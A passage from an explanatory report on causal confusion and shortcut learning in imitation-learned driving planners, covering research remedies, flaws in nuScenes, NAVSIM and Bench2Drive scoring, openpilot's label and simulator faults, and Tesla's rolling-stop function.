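Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far, since a driver who was braking a moment ago should often still be braking. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. It can use this to infer whatever the two actions have in common, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding that part and removes only what is left. In words, the training objective is:

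error in the next action + λ × information in the summary − α × adversary's error about the previous action

The encoder and decoder are trained to minimise this total, while the adversary is trained to minimise its own error. The numbers λ and α weight the parts of the total. The middle term discourages the encoder from passing on details the decoder doesn't need.

Wen and colleagues compared the result with plain behaviour cloning, the subset search of de Haan and colleagues, and the method of Ross and colleagues, which asks an expert about situations the policy gets into. The table shows average rewards. Higher is better, which for Reacher means closer to zero.

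| Task | Plain cloning with history | Subset search | Adversary | Repeated expert queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | could not run | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 145 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | could not run | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −68 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 474 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 714 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

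Training with the adversary did better than plain cloning in every task and more than doubled the reward in Hopper and Walker2D. Querying the expert did better still, but it took 500,000 queries for Humanoid and 1,000 for each of the other tasks. The subset search did worse than plain cloning in all four tasks where it could run. Wen and colleagues think it failed to separate the inputs properly, a weakness already seen with the mixed MountainCar inputs.

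These robots received joint positions as input. Wen and colleagues report that their method did not yet improve results significantly with images, so it was not ready for a policy that drives from camera images.

### ChauffeurNet

Waymo had met the same problem with a planner meant for real cars. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained it on about 60 days of human driving (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018). Other software first draws the scene from above, including the road, traffic lights, intended route and boxes for other road users. A trail of dots marks where the car has been over the past eight seconds. The planner turns these drawings into a path for the next two seconds.

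Drivers slow down before a stop sign, so the planner could learn to stop only when the trail of the car's past positions shows that it is already slowing. When the planner drives by itself, no human driver starts to slow the car, so it would go past the sign. Bansal and colleagues therefore used dropout, randomly erasing all of the trail except the car's current position in half of the training examples. This trains the planner to use other cues that explain the driver's behaviour, such as the sign.

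Dropout does not address mistakes that the recorded drivers never made, so the team also altered some of the recorded paths. They moved the car's position midway through a recording by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and extra penalties taught the planner to avoid doing either. The team gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the planner would not learn to swerve. In the final version, they also ignored the human driver's path in a random half of the training examples and applied only the extra penalties.

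Bansal and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version in a closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

- With a car parked at the roadside, every version except the final one collided in about half of the runs. The final version collided in 10%, and some of those runs may have left too little time to avoid the parked car.
- After starting off-centre on the approach to a bend, the version without altered paths never recovered. Adding them led to recovery in half of the runs, and the last two versions always recovered.
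- Behind a slow car, the final version did worse than the one before it. At the highest closing speeds it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

The simplest version of the planner stayed closer to the recorded human paths than the final version but drove much worse, so an open-loop test would have ranked the wrong planner higher.

The team also ran a counterfactual test on the final version, simulating 20 situations with and without a stop sign and another 20 with and without other vehicles. The planner behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that it responded to the sign and the vehicles. The experiments cannot establish whether dropout was responsible, because every version in the comparison used it.

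Dropout gave mixed results in other researchers' tests. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than their own remedy, and that among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. Wen and colleagues found that it did worse than plain cloning in five of six robot tasks. They point out that engineers can easily drop a cue that is separate in the input, as ChauffeurNet's trail is. In the robot tasks, the previous action was spread across all the earlier joint positions, and dropping those also removed useful information about speed.

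Bansal and colleagues also used the final version to drive a real Waymo car in place of the car's usual planner. They report that it handled stop signs and turns and drove for long periods without leaving its path, but they support this with videos and give no failure rate. They also say the planner was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Even so, a test on a real car is considerably stronger evidence than there is for the other remedies in this section, which their developers tested only in simulation.

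### Gaze and lane centres

More recent remedies add information about what should matter. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the demonstrator's gaze. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian probably looks at the pedestrian and ignores the brake light on the dashboard. An eye tracker records where the driver looks, and software turns this into a map with bright areas around those points. The map also shows, more faintly, where the driver looked slightly earlier and later, because drivers remember what they have just seen and often look at something shortly before it matters.

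Training then minimises the usual imitation error plus a penalty, which grows when the parts of the image that most activate the network differ from the parts where the person looked. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. In a version of the games that displayed the previous action on the screen, the method improved on plain cloning by an average of 27% across 15 games, compared with 18% for the best competing method used alone. In CARLA, they chose ten driving tasks that seemed especially likely to produce causal confusion. The method raised the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for faults such as collisions, by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. The abstract's much larger figures, 179% and 76%, compare this method's gain with the gains of other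 methods.

The gain in CARLA is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers trained only one policy per method and chance variation in training alone can produce large differences. A more basic limit is that gaze can steer a policy away from a symbol in the corner of a screen, but the previous action has no single location in a sequence of images that a driver could ignore. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design their method for the copycat problem.

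*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem mainly to the recorded paths. Human drivers wander slightly from the centre of the lane because of habit, weather or imprecise steering, and a planner that copies these movements may associate them with something irrelevant in the scene. The paper calls this causal confusion too, although it comes from a flawed example rather than a misleading input.

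The planner therefore learns partly from what its own perception stage detects. Where the recorded human path runs close to the detected centre of the lane, the planner is trained to follow the centre line instead. It also learns to choose between the current lane and the lanes on either side. Training penalises the planner when its path overlaps with the predicted position of another road user. The human recording still shows which lane to choose, and it serves as the target path where no suitable centre line exists.

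On Bench2Drive, a set of difficult scenarios in CARLA, the planner scored 78.08 for driving, while VAD-Base, the published planner on which they based their design, scored 42.35. It completed 49% of the routes successfully, compared with 15%. Its comfort score fell from 46 to 12, however. In merging and overtaking, average success rose in steps:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15% |
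| With lane centres as targets | 25% |
| With lane choice added | 34% |
| With the overlap penalty added | 54% |

These steps are good evidence that the combination improves driving in the simulator. They don't establish that it does so by reducing causal confusion, because a planner that stays in its lane and keeps clear of other cars would score better anyway. A tester could check this by removing irrelevant objects from the scene, as Guo and colleagues did with CADET, and seeing whether the new planner's path changes less than the old one's.

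Huang and colleagues also trained a version without any penalty for departing from the human path. In the open-loop test, its average distance from the recorded path was more than three times that of the imitation-only version (2.89 against 0.87). However, it succeeded in 33% of the merging and overtaking scenarios, compared with 15% for the imitation-only version.

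## Planners that score well without looking at the road

Many of the best-known end-to-end planners earned their published scores in open-loop tests, without driving. Their developers ran these tests on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. In 2023 two research groups found that a small network with no camera input could match those scores.

### What the nuScenes score measures

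At each recorded moment, the planner outputs six positions for the car over the next three seconds. The tester measures how far each one lies from the recorded car's position at the same time, then averages the distances over the first second, the first two seconds and all three seconds. The main score, usually called the L2 error, is the mean of those three averages, in metres.

Developers usually report a collision rate too. A program places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps another road user. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that the usual program divided the scene into half-metre squares. These squares were so coarse that the program counted about 2% of the recorded human paths as collisions, although the car had not hit anything.

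### Planning from the car's own motion

Zhai and colleagues gave their network 21 numbers. Twelve describe the car's position and heading at four recent moments, six describe its current speed and acceleration, and three encode the command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network receives no information about the road or anyone else on it. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base and 1.03 for UniAD, two widely cited planners that use cameras. The network collided slightly more often than VAD-Base (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three moments out of 4,819.

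The error was 0.97 metres with past positions alone. Adding acceleration cut it to 0.49, adding speed to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. The command also reveals part of the answer, because the researchers followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. They call their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

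The past positions are also questionable, because a human driver produced them. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore left them out and scored several planners with the same program. They added their own measure of how often planned paths run into the edge of the road.

| Planner | Average distance | Collisions with road users | Collisions with road edge |
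|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Network with own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, own motion included | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base, own motion included | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, own motion withheld | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD-Base, own motion withheld | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

The network without a camera beat both camera planners, UniAD and VAD-Base, on the distance measure. When the researchers withheld data about the car's own motion, both camera planners did worse than the rule that keeps the car going straight. Only the road-edge measure revealed the drawback of planning without a camera.

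Li and colleagues also ran counterfactual tests on VAD-Base. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, the planner could no longer detect any object or lane marking, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. With a speed reading of zero, the planner produced a path along which the car hardly moved, much like the stalled cars in the inertia problem.

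A car going half as fast covers about half the distance, so any planner should respond to its speed, and the altered readings don't establish a fault by themselves. The blank images are stronger evidence. They raised collisions with other road users from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the planner was making some use of its cameras, but most of its score came from the car's own motion, a dependence *shown by intervention*.

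The car's motion is a proxy here for the same reason as the dashboard light: it already contains the human driver's reaction.

### Why recordings of straight roads favour it

Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the nuScenes data as driving straight ahead. On such a stretch, a car's path over the next three seconds can be predicted almost entirely from its motion over the last second. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second slows by 0.2 metres per second every second, after three seconds it will be 0.9 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. A network that receives both the car's speed and its acceleration can predict nearly all of that shortfall.

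An average over mostly easy moments can hide failure on the hard ones. In a hypothetical test, 74 moments are straight driving and 26 require a view of the road. A planner that cannot see the road has an error of 0.2 metres on the straight moments and 0.8 metres on the others, for an average of about 0.36 metres. A planner that can see the road has an error of 0.4 metres on every moment. The blind planner has the better average, although its error is twice as large on the moments that require a view of the road.

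Li and colleagues found something similar when they trained their own simple camera planner to recognise the road layout as well. It ran into the road edge less often (2.60% against 4.26%), but its average distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. A developer who compared the two versions by distance error alone would have chosen the one that hit the road edge more often.

The collision score can mislead in the same way. UniAD has an optional last step that shifts the planned path away from other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of collisions with the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

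### The target point that pulls a car back into its lane

By 2023, planners trained on fixed recordings were completing long routes in the CARLA simulator with surprisingly little drift. Small steering errors add up in closed-loop tests, so these tests should expose a planner that ignores the road. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) traced the low drift to the way the simulator gives directions.

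The planner receives target points, which are map positions about 30 metres apart that mark the route. Each one lies in the centre of the lane, and the recorded driver always passes through it. A planner can therefore learn to aim for the next point. If the car drifts into a position unlike anything in the recordings, aiming for a nearby point brings it back to the centre of the lane and resets the accumulated error to zero.

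To test this, Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and lidar. One received target points, while the other received only commands such as "turn right at the next junction", which don't indicate where the lane is. The version with target points completed 84% of its route on average and never strayed far from it. The version with commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre. The researchers also forced cars out of their lane, and the planned paths then bent towards the nearest target point. The evidence that the points account for the recovery is good and is graded *shown by intervention*.

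The habit becomes dangerous when the next point is far away. If the point lies beyond a bend, the straight line to it cuts the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show scenes in which two different planners steer into the opposing lane. In one of these scenes, TransFuser had mapped the road correctly, but its planned path did not follow that map.

The researchers suspected a step in the middle of the network, where TransFuser averages an eight-by-eight grid describing its surroundings into one summary. This loses much of the information about where things are. They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, a component that can draw on particular squares of the grid and keeps track of their positions. They then added training images from a camera shifted and turned at random, so that the training also included examples of how to recover.

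| TransFuser with target points | Route completed | Driving score | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 84% | 39 | 1.04 |
| Transformer decoder | 93% | 43 | 0.55 |
| Transformer decoder and shifted images | 90% | 49 | 0.10 |

Fixed objects in CARLA stand only outside the lanes, so a car that hits one has left its lane. The drop in these collisions is more convincing than the rise in driving score, because the score varied by six to nine points between training runs. The finished planner, TransFuser++, scored 69 on a set of long routes, compared with 58 for the best earlier planner, but it also had more data, longer training and a separate output for speed.

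None of these changes removed the dependence on target points. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a real car may not have target points this accurate, and that CARLA's lanes contained no stationary obstacles to steer around. A tester could measure the remaining dependence by moving a target point sideways while keeping the road the same.

### CADET, step by step

Both studies changed inputs that the researchers already suspected. CADET, which Guo and colleagues used to audit the planner SparseDrive, searches for suspect inputs among the other road users, treating each recorded moment separately.

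1. SparseDrive turns six camera images into a list of road users and passes the 50 most confident detections to its planning stage.
2. CADET blanks one entry in the list, runs the planning stage again and measures how far the path moves. Dividing by the largest such movement at that moment gives the road user's influence, I, between 0 and 1.
3. A geometric rule gives each road user a relevance, ρ. This is the detection confidence, times a weight for the type of road user, times the larger of two numbers. One is the overlap with the car's corridor, which extends two metres to either side. The other is the urgency of a collision, which is zero for anything moving away or standing outside the corridor.
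4. The suspicion score is I × (1 − ρ). If ρ is at least 0.6, CADET sets the score to zero, which protects that road user. It masks everyone whose score exceeds 0.5, and the planner plans again without them.

CADET masks a roadside object with an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.05, because it scores 0.86. It does not mask a car ahead with an influence of 1 and a relevance of 0.8. The full formula also includes a factor for influence that varies with weather or place, but an audit of single moments cannot measure this.

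Guo and colleagues audited 81 moments from nuScenes, and CADET masked an average of 1.63 road users per moment. The open-loop error rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, although they describe it as unchanged. Even an unchanged error would not be evidence that the masking was safe, because the error is barely affected by which road users a planner depends on.

The geometric rule is the weakest part of the method. If SparseDrive detects a car directly ahead with a confidence of only 0.3, and the weight for cars is 1, the car's relevance cannot exceed 0.3, which is too low for protection. If the car is also the most influential road user at that moment, its suspicion score is at least 0.7, and CADET removes it from the plan. The formula allows this case, although Guo and colleagues write that the protection rule prevents such cases. A pedestrian waiting outside the corridor gets a relevance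 of zero, even with the extra weight for pedestrians, because the weight multiplies that zero.

The finding that an irrelevant road user can influence the plan as much as a relevant one also needs care, because it compares the most influential irrelevant road user at each moment with the average relevant one. With about 50 candidates per moment, the largest effect will be high partly by chance. Both shifted the plan by only about 5%.

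CADET did well in 400 artificial scenes where the researchers had planted shortcuts, such as braking for a mailbox. About 95% of the objects it flagged were planted shortcuts, compared with 34% when they used influence alone. But the planner in those scenes was a simple stand-in, and most of the planted objects stood well off the car's path, where the geometric rule works best. The only real planner they audited was SparseDrive, and they never let it drive. CADET also blanks only other road users, so it would miss a planner's dependence on the car's own speed or on a target point. It is useful for finding possible shortcuts to check in a closed-loop test, but it is too early to let it remove road users from the planner's input in a moving car.

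### The tests that replaced it, and how planners can game them

Researchers still use nuScenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from July 2026, lists it among the common open-loop tests but advises treating such scores as auxiliary. Two newer benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, are now the main ones for comparing end-to-end planners.

NAVSIM uses recordings of real driving and leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed. The planner sees one moment and commits to a path for four seconds. A simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the first version, in which each part runs from 0 to 1:

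score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two parts multiply the rest, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. A network that receives only the car's own motion scores 66.4 out of 100, far below the best camera planners, so the old shortcut no longer gives the best score.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed the camera images from a planner called DrivoR and replaced them with stored descriptions of what cameras had seen near the same spot on up to ten earlier drives. The planner had information about the street and its own motion but none about the traffic in front of it. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras.

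It did this partly by driving more cautiously where traffic is usually dense. It also stopped at some red lights and crossings, but in most of these cases the recorded car was already braking when the test began, so the planner was again relying on the car's own motion instead of the reason to stop. The second version of NAVSIM adds simulated views from shifted positions and traffic that reacts to the car, but the planner with memories still scored nearly as well as the one with cameras. DrivoR may well use its cameras to watch traffic, but its score is not evidence that it does.

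The same replacement lowered the planner's score much more on the 220 closed-loop routes of Bench2Drive. But Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found a weakness in this benchmark too, in the program that turns a planned path into steering. The program steers towards the next target point instead of the planner's own path whenever the angle to the target point is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames.

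Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the override off on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer succeeded on any route, while VAD's score stayed almost the same (52.37 and 52.49). They also ran a dummy that uses no sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the target points. It scored 48.57. Ten routes is a small sample, but the dummy scored so close to VAD, and to UniAD with the override on, that such scores are poor evidence that a planner perceives the road.

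Standing still raises a planner's comfort score in Bench2Drive, because the score counts comfortable seconds and a stationary car always counts as comfortable. Across eight planners, the score correlated almost perfectly with time spent standing still (r = 0.97). The drop in comfort that Huang and colleagues reported for their lane-centre planner may therefore be partly due to it getting stuck less often.

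Closed-loop tests on familiar kinds of scenes can also hide shortcuts. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent planners on pairs of familiar and altered scenes in the CARLA simulator and found widespread overfitting and shortcut learning. These results show a weakness in simulation but do not measure how often it would matter on a road.

A company can still use open-loop scores to track successive versions of its own planner, but they are poor evidence that one design drives better than another. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by a Waymo team in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as the team added data and computing power. The relationship held within one family of designs but not between designs. Guan and colleagues recommend combining at least one score from real recordings with a closed-loop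 test in which the traffic reacts.

Testers can also run a blind planner through every benchmark and measure how far other planners score above it. On the ten Bench2Drive routes with the override on, UniAD scored 4.85 points higher than the blind planner and VAD scored 3.80 points higher.

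## Openpilot's faults traced to labels and simulated images

Benchmark tests can show that a planner relies on the wrong thing, but they seldom show how training caused this. The company comma.ai has published explanations of how several such faults arose in its product openpilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while the driver supervises. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) describes openpilot as open-source software running on a $999 add-on device with a single camera. By 2024 it supported about 300 car models, according to comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.9.7*.

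Openpilot learns from video that owners upload. Each frame needs labels, such as the path the car took over the next few seconds and the positions of the lane lines. Comma generates almost all of these labels automatically because there is too much video for people to label by hand. The path labels depend on a program called the localizer, which uses the video and motion sensor data to compute how the car moved. A program makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, and a network can learn that mistake as a pattern, whereas mistakes in hand labelling are scattered and partly cancel out.

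### Three faults in the labels

In 2017 openpilot kept slightly too far to the right. Comma's staff noticed this while driving, but for months they could not explain it. They had few users, poor logs and no closed-loop simulation.

The main cause was the gyroscope, which measures how fast the device is turning. Gyroscopes usually read slightly off zero, and the phone software that Comma used corrected this error only when the car stood still. The error then changed as the device warmed up during the drive. It changed with temperature in much the same way on every device, so the labels were all skewed in the same direction.

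Even a tiny error matters. Suppose the gyroscope is wrong by 0.1 degrees per second (0.00175 radians) in a car travelling at 30 metres per second. After t seconds, the computed position is off to the side by

½ × 30 × 0.00175 × t² metres,

which comes to about 24 centimetres after three seconds. A policy that predicted the driver's real path would be 24 centimetres away from this label, while a policy that drifted to the right could match it exactly. An open-loop test on new recordings would also favour the drifting policy, because the same program labelled those recordings. Comma says that a better localizer, which accounted for the gyroscope's error accurately, fixed the bias.

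In 2019 owners complained that their cars were leaving the lane on clearly marked roads. Openpilot still used lane lines to steer, and in these cases it detected a line down the middle of the lane. Comma's engineers looked for more examples and found that all of them were in bright daylight. They found the same false line in the training labels. Sunlight reflecting off the bonnet made a white patch, which the labelling software misidentified as a lane marking just in front of the car. The patch moved with the car, so when the software reconstructed the road, it drew a line down the middle of the lane. The engineers added correctly labelled examples of such reflections, retrained the lane-line detector that produced the labels, and trained a new driving model.

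The third complaint came in October 2020, when several owners reported that openpilot was crossing the inner lane line in turns. All the examples were long, sweeping turns at night, and the model's predicted path and lane lines both leaned towards the inside of the turn. The labels leaned the same way because the localizer had computed the car's motion wrongly. The localizer tracks points in the video from frame to frame. On an unlit road with a long continuous line, there was little else in view to track, so it tracked edges created by the headlights. Those edges move with the car, so they can't be used to measure its motion.

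Comma improved how the localizer matched points and made it reject implausible ones. The company says the retrained model resolved the complaints. The release notes from that time, copied in NewReleases' *github commaai/openpilot v0.8.1*, list a fix for a model that "would cut turns on empty roads at night". That the roads were empty fits the explanation, since other cars would have given the localizer something better to track.

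In all three cases the network had learned its labels correctly. A larger network, or longer training on the same labels, would have reproduced the errors more closely, so the data had to be fixed. The evidence for these causes is graded *stated by the developer*. Comma matched each complaint to the same error in the labels, which is persuasive, and made a change to address the suspected cause. But it doesn't report how many lane crossings occurred before and after the change, and the release that fixed the night-time turns also changed the model's performance in heavy rain and its position in turns generally.

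### Labels about the wrong person, and missing labels

Openpilot also uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. An earlier version of this model sometimes classified an attentive driver as distracted when a passenger appeared distracted. Some of the automatically generated labels for phone use had matched the passenger's behaviour more closely than the driver's. *openpilot 0.9.7* reports that Comma used a language model that can read images to look specifically at the driver and pick out the false labels. It says the retrained model was much improved but gives no error rate. The language model can make systematic mistakes too, so its corrections need checking.

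Training can also go wrong when a filter removes too many good examples. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), Comma describes a filter that had excluded 78% of low-speed frames from the data used to train openpilot to detect the car ahead. Comma reduced the share excluded to 52% and tested the new model in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. Comma says detection improved significantly, especially at low speed.

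Two other faults on Comma's list came from ordinary programming. One program shifted the camera lens during acceleration to keep the picture in focus. It suited the phones Comma used in 2019, but it blurred the picture when the company switched to a model that didn't need the correction. The other fault affected images smaller than the network's input. The training software filled the missing border by repeating the edge of the picture, while the software in the car filled it with zeros, which looked green. Comma made mistakes of this kind four times. In either case, an owner would have noticed only worse driving, and new labels would not have helped.

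### Teaching a car to recover

A policy can drive badly even when its labels are correct. In *Imitation Learning*, Comma's founder, geohot (2023), recalls that the company's first model predicted the steering angle from the camera image and drove for perhaps ten seconds before it drifted to one side of the lane.

Comma illustrates the reason with a driver on a long, straight motorway. The most likely path is straight ahead whether the driver is in the centre of the lane or 10 centimetres off it, because people seldom bother to correct such a small error. A policy that copies this behaviour never steers back to the centre, so its small errors add up.

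The first version of openpilot added a correction based on the detected lane lines. The car's driving therefore depended on labels for lane lines, which geohot points out have no clear definition. Comma wanted to stop using lane lines, so it needed examples of a car returning to a good path.

Comma made the simulated images from real recordings. Software shifts the simulated car away from the human driver's path and redraws the video as if the camera had moved too. The policy learns to return to the human path from the new position. Waymo's ChauffeurNet also learned from shifted positions, but its input was a drawing of the scene from above, which software can redraw cleanly. Comma had to redraw camera images, and its first method stretched each image as if everything in it lay flat on the road. This worked for small shifts but distorted cars, trees and buildings.

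### Policies that read the distortion

The simulator leaves the image unchanged when the car is on the path the human drove, but warps it by a matching amount when the car is, for example, half a metre to the left. A policy can therefore steer back to the path using only the strength and direction of the warping, without using the road itself.

In the simulator this rule works at every position. Using the road itself to estimate where a human would drive is harder and less precise, so the policy learns to rely on the warp instead. Comma calls such policies cheaters. A real camera never produces a warped image, so on the road the policy always predicts that the car is already on the ideal path and never corrects a drift.

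The warp is a proxy that is particularly hard to detect. Closed-loop tests in the same simulator also fail to reveal it, because the simulator draws each new image with the same flaws. Comma found that these policies worked in simulation but failed in real cars.

### Hiding the clue

Comma considered making a simulator without visible flaws too hard, so in 2021 it tried to keep the information about the warp from reaching the policy. The method has two stages:

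1. A vision network learns to predict the human path from ordinary, unwarped video. It condenses each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. A penalty during training discourages it from passing on more information than it needs.
2. The engineers freeze this network and train a new policy in the simulator. The policy receives only the condensed list and never sees the image.

With unwarped video, the vision network isn't rewarded for encoding warping, and the penalty discourages it from encoding useless information. Comma's tests showed that without the penalty, the list still contained information about the warp. The company says that with the penalty, the model worked both in simulation and in real cars. Comma released the model as an option in March 2021 and made steering without lane lines the default in July 2022, according to Schäfer's *Autonomy*.

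The first version of the fix was probably incomplete. According to release notes for a later model, also copied by NewReleases, "better anti-cheating methods" made the car hug less when it drives without lane lines.

The penalty was also difficult to tune, and it limited information only on average, so a single frame could carry more than intended. In *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022), Comma replaced it with random noise. The software scales the condensed list to a fixed overall strength and adds noise to every number during training. For a list of d numbers with a signal-to-noise ratio S, the standard formula from information theory caps the information in each frame at

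C = (d/2) × log₂(1 + S) bits.

Comma chose a limit of about 700 bits. For a list of 1,024 numbers, that is about 0.7 bits per number, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6.

The 2021 method keeps the clue out because the vision network learns from unwarped video, where information about the warp would not improve its predictions. The cap alone does not exclude the clue, since telling apart 64 different amounts of warp takes only six bits, which would easily fit within the cap.

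The same release introduced a better way to redraw the video, which estimates how far away each part of the scene is. This removed the assumption that everything lies flat on the road but introduced new flaws, since a reflection has no proper distance and the software has to invent whatever the original camera could not see. To check whether the policy was cheating by relying on these flaws, Comma tested it on images redrawn with different distance-estimation programs. This counterfactual test changes the flaws while keeping the road the same, so a policy that relied on one program's flaws should drive worse with another. Comma gives no scores from these tests.

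### When the simulated car moves wrongly

A simulator can also cause faults in a policy by modelling the car's motion inaccurately. In 2022, before the release of version 0.9.0, openpilot was again cutting turns, this time because the simulator approximated the sideways motion of a turning car too crudely. Owners would have seen much the same fault as in 2020, but correcting the labels again would not have fixed it. Comma improved the simulated motion and the software that plans the steering, and average turn-cutting fell by about 40%.

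When openpilot began to choose its own speed in an experimental mode, it also tended to keep whatever speed it started with, and might drive at 55 mph forever on an empty motorway. A real car's nose rises when it accelerates and dips when it brakes, but the simulator did not properly link this pitching to changes in speed. Comma says that a policy can exploit this lack of realism, but does not say what rule the policy learned.

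With realistic nose movements, two of six test runs settled at a good speed, compared with none of nine before. This is thin evidence for what Comma calls a much better result. If chance alone had decided which two of the 15 runs succeeded, both would have been among the six about one time in seven. *openpilot 0.11* (2026) also attributes the fault to the old simulator, which could reproduce only small changes of speed, so the policy was trained on few examples of a car speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed. Both explanations may be right, and the four runs that still failed suggest that the nose movements were not the whole problem.

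### A simulator that is itself learned

In *Autonomy*, Schäfer calls the quality of the simulator the company's biggest obstacle of recent years. Comma responded with a world model, a network that generates the next video frame from the previous ones and the car's movements. In 2025, its researchers trained driving policies in both a simulator that redraws video and a learned simulator, and argued that the learned one could overcome the limits of redrawn video with more data and computing power.

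Version 0.11 was the first release whose driving model Comma trained entirely this way. The world model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving. It also receives frames from later in the recording, which show where the human driver ended up, so it can supply the steering and acceleration that lead there. The policy, a much smaller network, learns to predict those actions without the later frames.

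*openpilot 0.11* claims that a policy will not cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. This is doubtful, because a small network can learn a simple clue, and recognising a warped image was simple. If the generated video became blurrier whenever the car left the human path, a small policy could learn to use the blur. A better argument, which Schäfer also makes, is that generated video has less predictable flaws, since a flaw is only useful as a clue if it reliably correlates with the car's position.

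Comma shows the new policy recovering after the simulated car moves a metre to one side, but the same world model generates those images, so the test could miss a policy that uses flaws in them to steer. Evidence from real cars is more useful here. Comma reports that owners who try its development version now choose the experimental mode more often than the older speed control. This suggests the new model chooses speeds better, but it is little help in judging whether the policy steers by those flaws.

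### The procedure, and what it needs

Taken together, Comma's repairs suggest this order of work:

1. Collect complaints along with the recordings from those drives.
2. Find more cases and look for what they share, such as bright sunlight or long turns at night.
3. Check that the images reaching the network in the car match those it received in training. A blurred picture or a wrongly filled border needs a software fix.
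4. Find training examples recorded under the same conditions and compare their labels with the video. If they contain the same error, look for the fault in the program that made them.
5. If the labels are right, check the simulator. Change how it draws or moves the car, keep the road the same, and see whether the policy's driving changes.
6. Repair the source of the error. Remove any examples that the repaired program still labels wrongly.
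7. Retrain, changing as little else as possible, and run the new model on the collected cases before testing it on the road.

Comma followed the advice in step 7 when it prepared to change simulators. *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) explains that the new simulator produced five frames per second instead of 20, so the company first trained a model at that rate in the old simulator to check that the lower rate did no harm.

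For the first two steps, engineers need examples they can replay. Owners can now submit a link and a short description, and a program prepares a report with a video clip. Waymo uses software to search its whole fleet's driving for such examples.

Steps 4 and 6 require access to the labels and to the program that made them. An outsider could establish that a car cuts turns at night, but could not tell from its driving whether the labels or the simulated motion caused this. Retraining also has to be quick enough to test more than one explanation. By the end of 2022, Comma had cut the time to train a model from about a week to 36 hours.

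This procedure finds labels that misrepresent what the driver did. Comma trains its policy to predict the most likely human path, assuming that human mistakes are mostly scattered departures from normal driving. If most drivers share a bad habit, the most likely path includes it, and checking the labels in step 4 would reveal no error.

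## Rolling stops and other habits copied from human drivers

US law requires a full stop at stop signs, but many drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll through. Tesla's cars have done the same in two episodes. In the first, engineers had written the behaviour into the software as an option. In the second, Tesla had trained a planner on recordings of people who, by the company's count, rarely come to a full stop.

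### The option Tesla programmed

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets while a person supervises. On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent its early test users a version with a function called "rolling stop". Tesla described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety. The car rolled through a junction only if seven conditions held:

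1. The function was switched on in the car's FSD settings.
2. The junction was an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. The car had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

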